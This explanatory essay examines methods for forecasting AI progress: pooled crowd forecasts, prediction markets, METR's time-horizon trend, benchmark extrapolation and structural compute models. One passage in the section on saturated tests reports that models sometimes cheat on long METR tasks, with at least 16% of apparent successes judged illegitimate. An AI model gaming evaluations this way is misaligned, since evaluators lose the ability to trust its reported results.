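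The Good Judgment Project's final formula also weighted forecasts by how recent they were and by the forecaster's record. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the settings for the fourth season, which the project had tuned on the first three. For ordinary teams, the formula used only the most recent 20% of forecasts on each question, gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of a middling one, and extremized by 1.5. It extremized less for superforecasters, by 1.32, as the coin example would suggest for people who share more information. With the other settings tuned, averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds were about equally accurate for the superforecasters, scoring 0.156 and 0.157.

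### Polls against prediction markets

A prediction market combines opinions without an organiser choosing a formula. Traders buy and sell contracts that might pay $1 if an event happens, in which case a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 30%. Unlike a pool that gives each member one vote, the market weights opinions by the money behind them. Traders with strong evidence can buy more, and those who are often right end up with more to spend.

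*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, an earlier study by the same group, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or to polls, in which forecasters state probabilities directly. Over two seasons and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. The team polls' lead was largest at the start of long questions.

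Those markets used an order book, in which each trade needs someone willing to take the other side. If few people are interested in a question, a well-informed trader may find nobody to trade with, and the price becomes outdated. An automated market maker avoids this problem because it is a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it after each trade. In the economist Robin Hanson's design, the log-odds of the price equal the number of "yes" shares sold minus the number of "no" shares sold, divided by a constant. The Good Judgment Project set the constant at 250, so for a contract that pays $100 if the answer is "yes", buying 100 "yes" shares raises the price from $50 to $59.87.

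Atanasov and colleagues compared the two designs on 147 questions, randomly assigning more than 650 people to each. The automated market scored 0.211 and the order book 0.245. The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's life, when traders may not want to tie up money for months. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the link with the number of traders was weak and traders chose their own questions. Long-range AI questions would have the same problem because their payoffs are years away.

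Market prices can leave out information that traders have. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) compared market prices with the probabilities the traders reported when asked directly. Combining the two was significantly more accurate than using prices alone. The study used the Good Judgment Project's markets, which ran on play money, so the gap may differ where traders risk real money.

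### A small skilled group or a large crowd

In the fourth season, the project could compare the effect of skill with that of group size. Superforecasters and ordinary forecasters answered 136 questions in both team polls and automated markets. Each system had more than three times as many ordinary forecasters as superforecasters.

| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
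| Market price | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team polls, simple average | 0.228 (430 people) | 0.166 (139 people) |
| Team polls, weighted and extremized | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Using superforecasters instead of ordinary forecasters cut the error by about a fifth in both polls and markets. The difference between polls and markets was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Weighting and extremizing helped ordinary teams more than superforecasters, but a simple average of superforecasters still beat the full formula applied to ordinary forecasters. The number of superforecasters mattered little. Random pairs of their teams, with 24 to 28 people per pair, had an average error of 0.176, and every pair tested beat the full formula applied to 430 ordinary forecasters.

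The two groups were about equally well calibrated. The superforecasters were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and adjusting an average cannot add that knowledge. In the formula *b*² + *s*²/*n*, recruiting more people reduces only the scatter, *s*²/*n*, and a few dozen people already remove most of it.

Finding the skilled group, however, took the Good Judgment Project thousands of volunteers and several seasons of about a hundred questions or more. Even then, the rankings were noisy. Ordinary forecasters' positions in one season correlated with their positions in the next at 0.38 in polls and only 0.20 in markets. The superforecasters were also not assigned to polls or markets at random, which weakens the comparison between those two systems. A commenter on *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a post about forecasting data, describes the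 practical choice as one between five excellent forecasters at $200 an hour and 200 anonymous ones who will work for almost nothing, and knew of no good data on the best mix for a fixed budget. Skill is even harder to identify in AI forecasting because there are few independent questions.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Much public forecasting of AI happens on Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and give probabilities. For each question, Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It takes each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to *e* raised to the power √*n*. With 100 forecasters, the newest 12 forecasts carry about half the total weight, so a dozen people reacting to news can shift the result substantially. A forecast expires after 10% of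 the question's lifetime unless its owner confirms it or changes this setting. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question opens so that the first answers do not anchor the rest, and it leaves out forecasts by bots unless a user chooses to include them.

The essay *Metaculus and medians* includes a trader's complaint that people can't size their bets on Metaculus, so somebody guessing counts as much as an expert. Metaculus tried to correct for this with the Metaculus Prediction, which it produced alongside the Community Prediction until November 2024. The Metaculus Prediction recalibrated forecasters and weighted them by past accuracy. Metaculus reports that on questions resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction (on the usual scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better). According to a comment on *exploring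 metaculus community predictions*, the scores over all questions were 0.122 and 0.127, with larger differences in some categories, including AI.

These gains are much smaller than the 11% reduction in the ordinary teams' error that the Good Judgment Project got from its full formula. This may be because Metaculus users can see the community forecast for most of the time a question is open, so the best forecasters' information may already have influenced everyone else's answers. The comparison also does not fully answer the trader, because someone with a good general record may not know anything special about a particular question.

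## How does trend extrapolation work, and how well has it predicted AI capabilities?

Trend extrapolation relies on a series of measurements, whereas a pooled forecast depends on its members' beliefs, however they are weighted. The analyst chooses a measure of AI ability, transforms it so that steady progress appears as a straight line, fits the line, extends it to the date in question, and states how far off the forecast could be. An analysis in March 2025 applied all five steps to the best-known trend in AI, the growth of time horizons, and results from newer models have tested that trend since.

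### Fitting a line to time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a set success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the measure because no ordinary benchmark works for both a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2025.

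Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times as fast. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, and METR ran 12 leading models about eight times on each one.

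Models failed more often on longer tasks, so the team fitted a curve for each model that relates success to length:

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

Here *t* is the time a human needs, and *h* and *β* come from the fit. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are 1 to 1, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 110-minute horizon succeeds on 80% of 22-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour tasks. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed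 on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Between 2019 and April 2025, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. That is nearly 12 doublings in about six years, and on an ordinary chart almost all of them would lie flat along the bottom. Kwa and colleagues therefore took the logarithm of each horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line, and fitted that line against the models' release dates. If *T*₀ is the horizon today and *d* is the doubling time, the horizon after a time *t* is

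*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The fit gave a doubling time of 207 days, a little under seven months. To see how much this depended on the particular tasks, the team randomly resampled the tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitted the line each time, which gave a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

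The slope of METR's trend is more trustworthy than any single time horizon. If every horizon were ten times too long, the corrected line on a log scale would be lower but have the same slope. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so at 207 days per doubling, the predicted date for any given level would be nearly two years later. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The check could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the slope.

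A straight line also assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted through the 2-to-30-minute range will make progress there look faster than it was.

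### How the 2025 predictions held up

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to a horizon of 167 hours, one month of full-time human work. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They also found that o3 was further above the line than chance would easily explain (*p* = 0.006), and that the trend was faster when fitted only to models from 2024 and 2025. On that faster trend, a one-month horizon would probably come in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in a line fitted to seven models.

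Suppose an analyst in April 2025 had extended o3's 110 minutes at both rates. The measured values in the table come from METR and from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Predicted, 7-month doubling | Predicted, 4-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.7 hours | 3.7 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.7 hours | 6.2 hours | about 5 hours |
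| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4.9 hours | 10.4 hours | about 12 hours |

In August 2025 the slower line looked right or even too fast, but six months later even the faster line was too slow. The estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the bottom of that interval is above the slower line's prediction. The comparison is inexact because METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, and METR (2026) noted in that release that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

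Estimates of the doubling time shrank as these models arrived.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2024 only | 143 days | 5.9 times |
| ryan_greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 only | about 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's fit as of October 2026 | after 2023 | about 129 days | 7.1 times |

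The third row comes from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the last comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Metavert's interval of 104 to 158 days lies entirely below the first fit's interval of 166 to 240 days.

The first interval covered only how precisely the data up to 2025 determined the average slope over that period, assuming that the slope stayed the same. Kwa and colleagues said that it left out future changes in the trend and doubts about real-world relevance, which they thought accounted for most of the uncertainty. Anyone who treats such an interval as the full range of possible outcomes will be overconfident. If horizons keep doubling every 129 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they will reach 167 hours around June 2027, about two years before the original central estimate.

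### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that AI capabilities in general, not only time horizons, had been improving faster since 2024. Forecasters then had to decide whether to extend the slower long-term trend or the faster recent one. After one year, a four-month doubling time gives a horizon 2.4 times as long as a seven-month doubling time does, and after two years six times as long.

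General forecasting research doesn't settle which trend to extend. The simple methods that did well in the M competitions give recent values the most weight, which favours the new trend. But among Tetlock's crude rules, a cautious extension of recent change beat an aggressive one, and six years of data is a better basis than seven models. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd, who writes about AI, recalls facing this choice in early 2025 and often landing about halfway between the two trends. Progress then stayed on the faster one.

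Reasoning about causes didn't reliably help either. Companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. ryan_greenblatt describes a reasonably compelling argument that this could lead to an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which was closer to both trend lines than to the argument's forecast.

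In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, their doubling time would fall from about 129 days to about 65. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. An analyst at the end of 2026 therefore has to choose again between a better-documented trend and a faster, newer one.

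A trend line fitted to recent data can still underestimate progress. One group of researchers measured time horizons for models that must answer without writing out any reasoning first. Their median prediction, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Before the end of 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put one OpenAI model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test, but even its low end is about twice the prediction for 2028.

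### Extending benchmark scores

For benchmark scores, analysts extend the trend in log-odds, as with the invented benchmark earlier. On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. The first changes the odds from 1 to 49 to 1 to 24, which roughly doubles them, and the second changes them from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25. Going from 10% to 12% multiplies the odds by only 1.23. Someone who thinks in percentage points sees 2% to 4% as almost no progress, and Todd names this mistake as one reason for forecasting progress that was too slow.

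METR's curve gives a reason to expect straight lines on this scale. A model's odds of success on a task of length *t* are (*h* / *t*)^*β*, so if its horizon *h* doubles at regular intervals, each doubling multiplies its odds on any one task by the same factor. At sevenfold growth a year and a *β* of 0.86, the odds rise about 5.4 times a year. A benchmark's average score will follow this pattern only roughly because its tasks vary in difficulty.

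FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, shows how well trend extrapolation can work and how much it can depend on the choice of starting score. The best score in late 2024 was 2.0%, and then o3 reached 24%. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the best score at 40.7%. The calculation below extends a line in log-odds from each of the two starting scores through 40.7%.

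| Starting score, late 2024 | Growth of the odds in 2025 | Projection for September 2026 | Projection for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0%, before o3 | 34 times | 91% | 96% |
| 24%, with o3 | 2.2 times | 55% | 60% |

The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd. The steeper line was nearly right, though slightly too low, while the other missed by about 40 points. The two starting scores come from almost the same moment, so the whole gap depends on how to treat o3's jump. Starting from 2.0% assumes that such jumps are part of the trend and that another will follow, whereas starting from 24% treats o3 as a one-off. An analyst at the end of 2025 could not have worked out from the arithmetic which was correct. A straight line also fits any two points perfectly, which leaves no errors from which to estimate the uncertainty.

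The scores do not all refer to the same questions. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) describes a private set of 290 problems dated 28 February 2025, so both starting scores come from earlier versions. A bigger change came on 12 June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in the main set and removed five, leaving 295, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Across the whole benchmark, 42% of problems had contained errors. A score from September 2026 comes after that correction. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction generally raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar.

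Some of the rise from 40.7% to 94% therefore came from better answer keys. As a rough adjustment, if a fifth of the old problems had keys that no correct answer could match, the earlier scores of 2.0%, 24% and 40.7% would become 2.5%, 30% and 51%. The two lines would then lead to 98% and 71% at the end of 2026, instead of 96% and 60%. The steeper line still comes much closer, though the flatter one misses by less than before.

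OpenAI's access to the benchmark is another possible distortion. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237 of them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it did not have. One would expect a difference in this direction if access had helped, but it was not statistically significant.

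### A projected date for matching superforecasters

Analysts have also extrapolated AI's forecasting ability. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, poses questions to AI forecasters (language models that produce probabilities, usually with search tools and a fixed procedure) and compares their accuracy with superforecasters'. The institute fitted a line to the scores of successive models and projected that it would reach the superforecasters' level in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

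In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, runs several models and has another model combine their reasoning into a final forecast. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the best entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. The data are therefore consistent with these systems and superforecasters being equally accurate, but don't establish that they are.

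ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Computer programs generate some from published data, such as share prices and economic statistics. These suit AI because much of the work is looking up figures and finding base rates. The others come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May. In July, an AI system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions for the first time.

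Parity likely came about four months before the projected date, well within the interval. The trend line's projection succeeded, but an interval of more than two years was not hard to hit. The human data are also old. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute estimates statistically how they would have done on later questions, and it warns that this estimate grows less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. If they do better than estimated, the date of parity will move later.

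The trend cannot continue for long, because even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score above zero unless every event is certain in advance. Nobody knows exactly what that minimum score is.

### When the test runs out

Extrapolation needs new measurements, but good models quickly solve most of the tasks in existing tests. METR's task set contained 19 tasks that would take a human more than eight hours. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Because few tasks were still too hard for the model, the data hardly limit how long its horizon might be, which is why the interval reaches 66 hours. By February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Since May, METR has warned on its website that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

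The long tasks are also the least well measured. In the January 2026 version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the rest would take them. Models sometimes cheat on the long tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

Benchmark percentages have the same problem near 100%. On FrontierMath's 295 problems, a score of 94% means about 18 wrong answers and 98% means about six. In log-odds, the rise from 94% to 98% is larger than the rise from 10% to 25%, yet a handful of faulty answer keys could produce or hide it.

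Evaluators answer this objection by building harder tests. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

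The concept of a time horizon may stop making sense for long projects. Cotra points out that almost any year-long project consists of smaller pieces, whereas an hour of debugging can't usefully be divided among several people. If a model could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a team of copies might manage projects of any size by splitting them up. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a project cleanly is itself a long task. But if it even partly works, the measured horizon will at some point grow much faster than exponentially, and extrapolating the earlier trend will give forecasts that are too low.

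### Measures chosen because they rise

The choice of benchmark can exaggerate progress, whether or not the person choosing it intends that. Test designers often select questions that current models get wrong, so scores on new benchmarks start near zero and can only rise. AI companies then train for the popular benchmarks. Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and benchmarks are easiest to build in those areas. A trend in checkable tasks may therefore overstate progress elsewhere.

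How much the choice matters is clear from four benchmarks that Epoch AI followed through 2025.

| Benchmark | Best score, late 2024 | Best score, end of 2025 | Growth of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 80.9% | 3.5 times |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 72.6% | 8.2 times |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 82% | 8.5 times |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40.7% | 34 times |

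All four rose, but an analyst who applied the rate from one to another could be wrong by a factor of ten. Progress on SWE-bench Verified also slowed as scores neared the ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, and all the models it had tested had together solved only 87%. A log-odds trend line that approaches 100% will overshoot on such a test.

The best way to test a trend is to check it on measures that weren't used to find it. When Kwa and colleagues left out their shortest tasks and fitted only the models from 2023 to 2025, the resulting line matched the trend back to 2019. They also found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, but with a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 207 days on their own tasks. METR later found similar exponential trends in other subject areas, although the time horizons differed greatly between areas. These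 results make it unlikely that the growth comes from a lucky choice of tasks, but the rate remains uncertain, since the two doubling times lead to very different predictions.

### When a trend will end

No exponential lasts forever, and a fitted line gives no warning of its end. The usual alternative is an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then flattens:

*S*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

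Here *K* is the ceiling, *r* the early growth rate and *m* the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. While the curve is far below the ceiling, it is almost exactly *K* × *e*^(−*rm*) × *e*^(*rt*), so we can estimate *r* and *K* × *e*^(−*rm*) from the data, but not *K* and *m* separately. A low ceiling reached soon and a high ceiling reached later fit equally well, and small changes in the data would move the estimated ceiling enormously. For this reason, METR does not fit S-curves to time horizons.

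Predictions that the trend is about to end have done badly so far. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) gives the example of a preprint by University of Pennsylvania researchers, which argued that METR's exponential was really an S-curve about to flatten. On the day the preprint came out, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models that stayed on the exponential trend. The predicted date was wrong, but the trend could still be an S-curve with a higher ceiling.

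Studying a benchmark's questions is another way to find a ceiling. Epoch AI looked at which FrontierMath problems any model had solved, allowed 10% for errors in the benchmark, and concluded that about 20% of problems were probably out of reach for the models of that time. That may have been true, but the next generation of models reached 94%, and the audit found errors in 42% of problems. A limit on current models is little help in extrapolation, which forecasts how later models will do.

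Kwa and colleagues listed forces that could change the slope of the trend. Training models to act independently and using AI to do AI research would speed up progress, and limits on computing power could slow it. Analysts cannot weigh these forces against each other by extending a trend line, so they must build a structural model to do that.

### From benchmarks to real work

The most damaging objection for practical purposes is that a trend in test scores may not track useful work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear goals that a computer can check, while most jobs are messier. In Kwa and colleagues' study, models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. METR therefore compares a two-hour horizon with what a new hire could do in two hours, rather than an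 experienced employee who knows the project.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Newsroom America reports similar weakness in METR's update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

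*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived from benchmarks with horizons that AI companies measured on their own internal work, both at 80% success. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general capability index because METR's tests no longer measure the best models well. The exact ratios are therefore uncertain, but the gap is still very large.

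A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would only delay a prediction. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 21 months at METR's current pace. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the benchmark trend will overstate both the level and the growth rate of the horizon for real work. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a lasting difference, and Kwa and colleagues found that performance on messier and cleaner tasks had improved at similar rates. However, their messier tasks were still benchmark tasks, so the newer data bear more directly on real work.

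Another reply is to extrapolate a real-world measure such as revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue grew 4.75-fold during 2025, from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion. At that rate, it would have reached about $75 billion in July 2026, but according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by then. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, which benchmarks do not show. But it also depends on prices and on how quickly businesses adopt new tools, so it does not directly measure how long a project AI can complete alone.

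## Do models that mix trends with judged inputs forecast better?

Analysts can use a structural model to explore what would happen to AI progress if chip supplies ran short or AI systems took over AI research, by changing one input and rerunning the calculation. Some inputs, such as chip prices, have been measured for years, but analysts have to guess the others. They often use judgment again at the end, when they adjust the date the model produces.

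### From computing power to a date

The best-known early example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that the foundation asked her when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra measured progress by the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. GPT-3, the most advanced model in 2020, took about 10²³. She could work out the date if she knew how many operations training human-level AI would take and how fast the number people could afford was growing.

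Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so Cotra started with guesses drawn from biology, which is why people call the report "biological anchors". Several were based on the computation a human brain does and varied with how far ahead the AI would need to plan. Another was all the computation animal brains have done during evolution. Cotra weighted the guesses by plausibility and averaged them, which gave roughly a trillion times GPT-3's training total.

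The speed of approach depends on three growth rates: how much more developers spend each year, how much more arithmetic a dollar buys, and how much less arithmetic improved algorithms need for the same result. Their product is the yearly growth in "effective" computation. If it stays constant,

years to wait = log(computation needed / computation available now) / log(yearly growth)

Cotra's inputs implied growth of about 3.6 times a year. At that rate, closing a trillionfold gap takes 12 / log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years, which leads to 2042. Her median was about 2050 because her report assumed that spending growth would slow. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

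### The parameter that was wrong

By 2026, most people who follow AI thought the forecast of the 2050s was far too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks for the reason using work by John Crox, who in 2025 checked the inputs of a later version of the model against Epoch AI's data. The researcher Tom Davidson built that version in 2023 by adding the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. The table uses Crox's figures, and the first entry and the waiting times are calculated from them.

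| Yearly growth | Cotra's and Davidson's inputs | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation (spending, prices, length of training) | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computation | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |
| Wait for a trillionfold increase | 22 years | 12 years |

Correcting only the algorithms input cuts the wait from 22 years to 13, and correcting only the computation input cuts it to 18, so most of the error was in the algorithms input. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model's forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

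Cotra took the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study, which found that the arithmetic needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She then lowered this rate, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not yet aim at human-level AI. Later research found that algorithms improve about ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the image task. Even without Cotra's reduction, the wait would have been 18 years. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

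Critics at the time mostly attacked the biological guesses, which mattered much less. If computation grows 3.6 times a year, a tenfold error in the estimate of how much is needed moves the date by less than two years. Astral Codex Ten notes that removing every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the result.

The report's uncertainty range was also too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that now seem most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation group Apollo Research, pointed out that the model treated quantities such as algorithmic progress as single fixed values. If Cotra had given each of them a range, the runs with fast algorithmic progress would have produced early dates, showing how much the forecast depended on that input.

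A commenter on Astral Codex Ten offered a less innocent explanation. Social pressure may have more or less fixed the conclusion beforehand, so that if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that she had little freedom because only one usable study existed. The commenter answered that the 2022 revision brought the date forward with about five changes, none of which simply raised algorithmic progress. Those changes show that Cotra had freedom elsewhere in the model, but not that she misused it. A modeller who guesses several inputs can reach a wide range of dates without assuming anything unreasonable.

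### The same inputs from tournament forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential risk with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Some questions covered quantities that Cotra had used as inputs to her model. Hadshar, writing with the institute, put the answers into a model by Epoch AI that resembles Cotra's but estimates the computation needed from measured trends in AI training instead of from biology.

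| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth from algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | | 3.75% | 16% |

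Transformative AI here means AI that makes world output in some year at least 15% higher than in any earlier year. Cotra's figure of 1.3 for algorithms falls inside the superforecasters' range, but their forecasts were about the same easy image test. Those low forecasts may have been right for that test and still wrong as an input for advanced AI.

The gap between the spending forecasts is harder to excuse. Cotra came fairly close to what companies went on to spend, whereas the superforecasters expected growth of at most 11% a year. Their figure is an average up to 2050, which explains part of the difference. But the teams' written reasons also included the idea that costs had stopped rising and the suggestion that "the recent spending spree was just researchers showing off".

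The last two rows show the largest disagreement. With the superforecasters' own cautious inputs, the structural model gives a 53% chance by 2070, while they gave 3.75%. They may have had good reasons to reject the model, for example that computation alone doesn't transform an economy. But the comparison shows that their scepticism about the date can't have come mainly from their views on algorithms and spending.

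### A model with a feedback loop

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, built its timelines model for the scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner published a rewritten version in December, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It estimates dates for a series of milestones, including an automated coder that could replace a leading company's entire programming staff and a superhuman AI researcher that would make the human researchers unnecessary too.

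The model starts from METR's time horizons and a guess at the horizon an automated coder needs. It links the horizon to effective computation, which grows through bigger training runs and better algorithms. Better algorithms come from research, which depends on coding, chips for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. As AI systems improve, they do more of the coding and later acquire research taste, so research speeds up and the next systems arrive sooner.

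Two things hold this loop back. New ideas get harder to find, and extra coders are of limited use when there aren't enough chips to run their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the key question is whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. The answer depends on one ratio. If the first doubling of research speed takes a time *T* and each later doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

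*T* × (1 − *bⁿ*) / (1 − *b*)

The April 2025 model had a *b* of about 0.7. The December model's median was 1.2, considering only improvements in taste, although 38% of its simulated runs had a *b* below 1. If the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes *b* times as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 10 months with a *b* of 0.7 and six and a half years with a *b* of 1.2. Nobody has observed *b* directly. Kokotajlo and his co-authors worked it out from other estimates, including how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various skills.

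### Curves that reach infinity

The same arithmetic applies to time horizons. METR's trend has a constant doubling time, but in the April 2025 model each doubling could also take less time than the last.

| Horizon to reach | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 37 | 27 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 55 | 34 |
| A hundred years of work | 88 | 42 |
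| Infinite | never | 50 |

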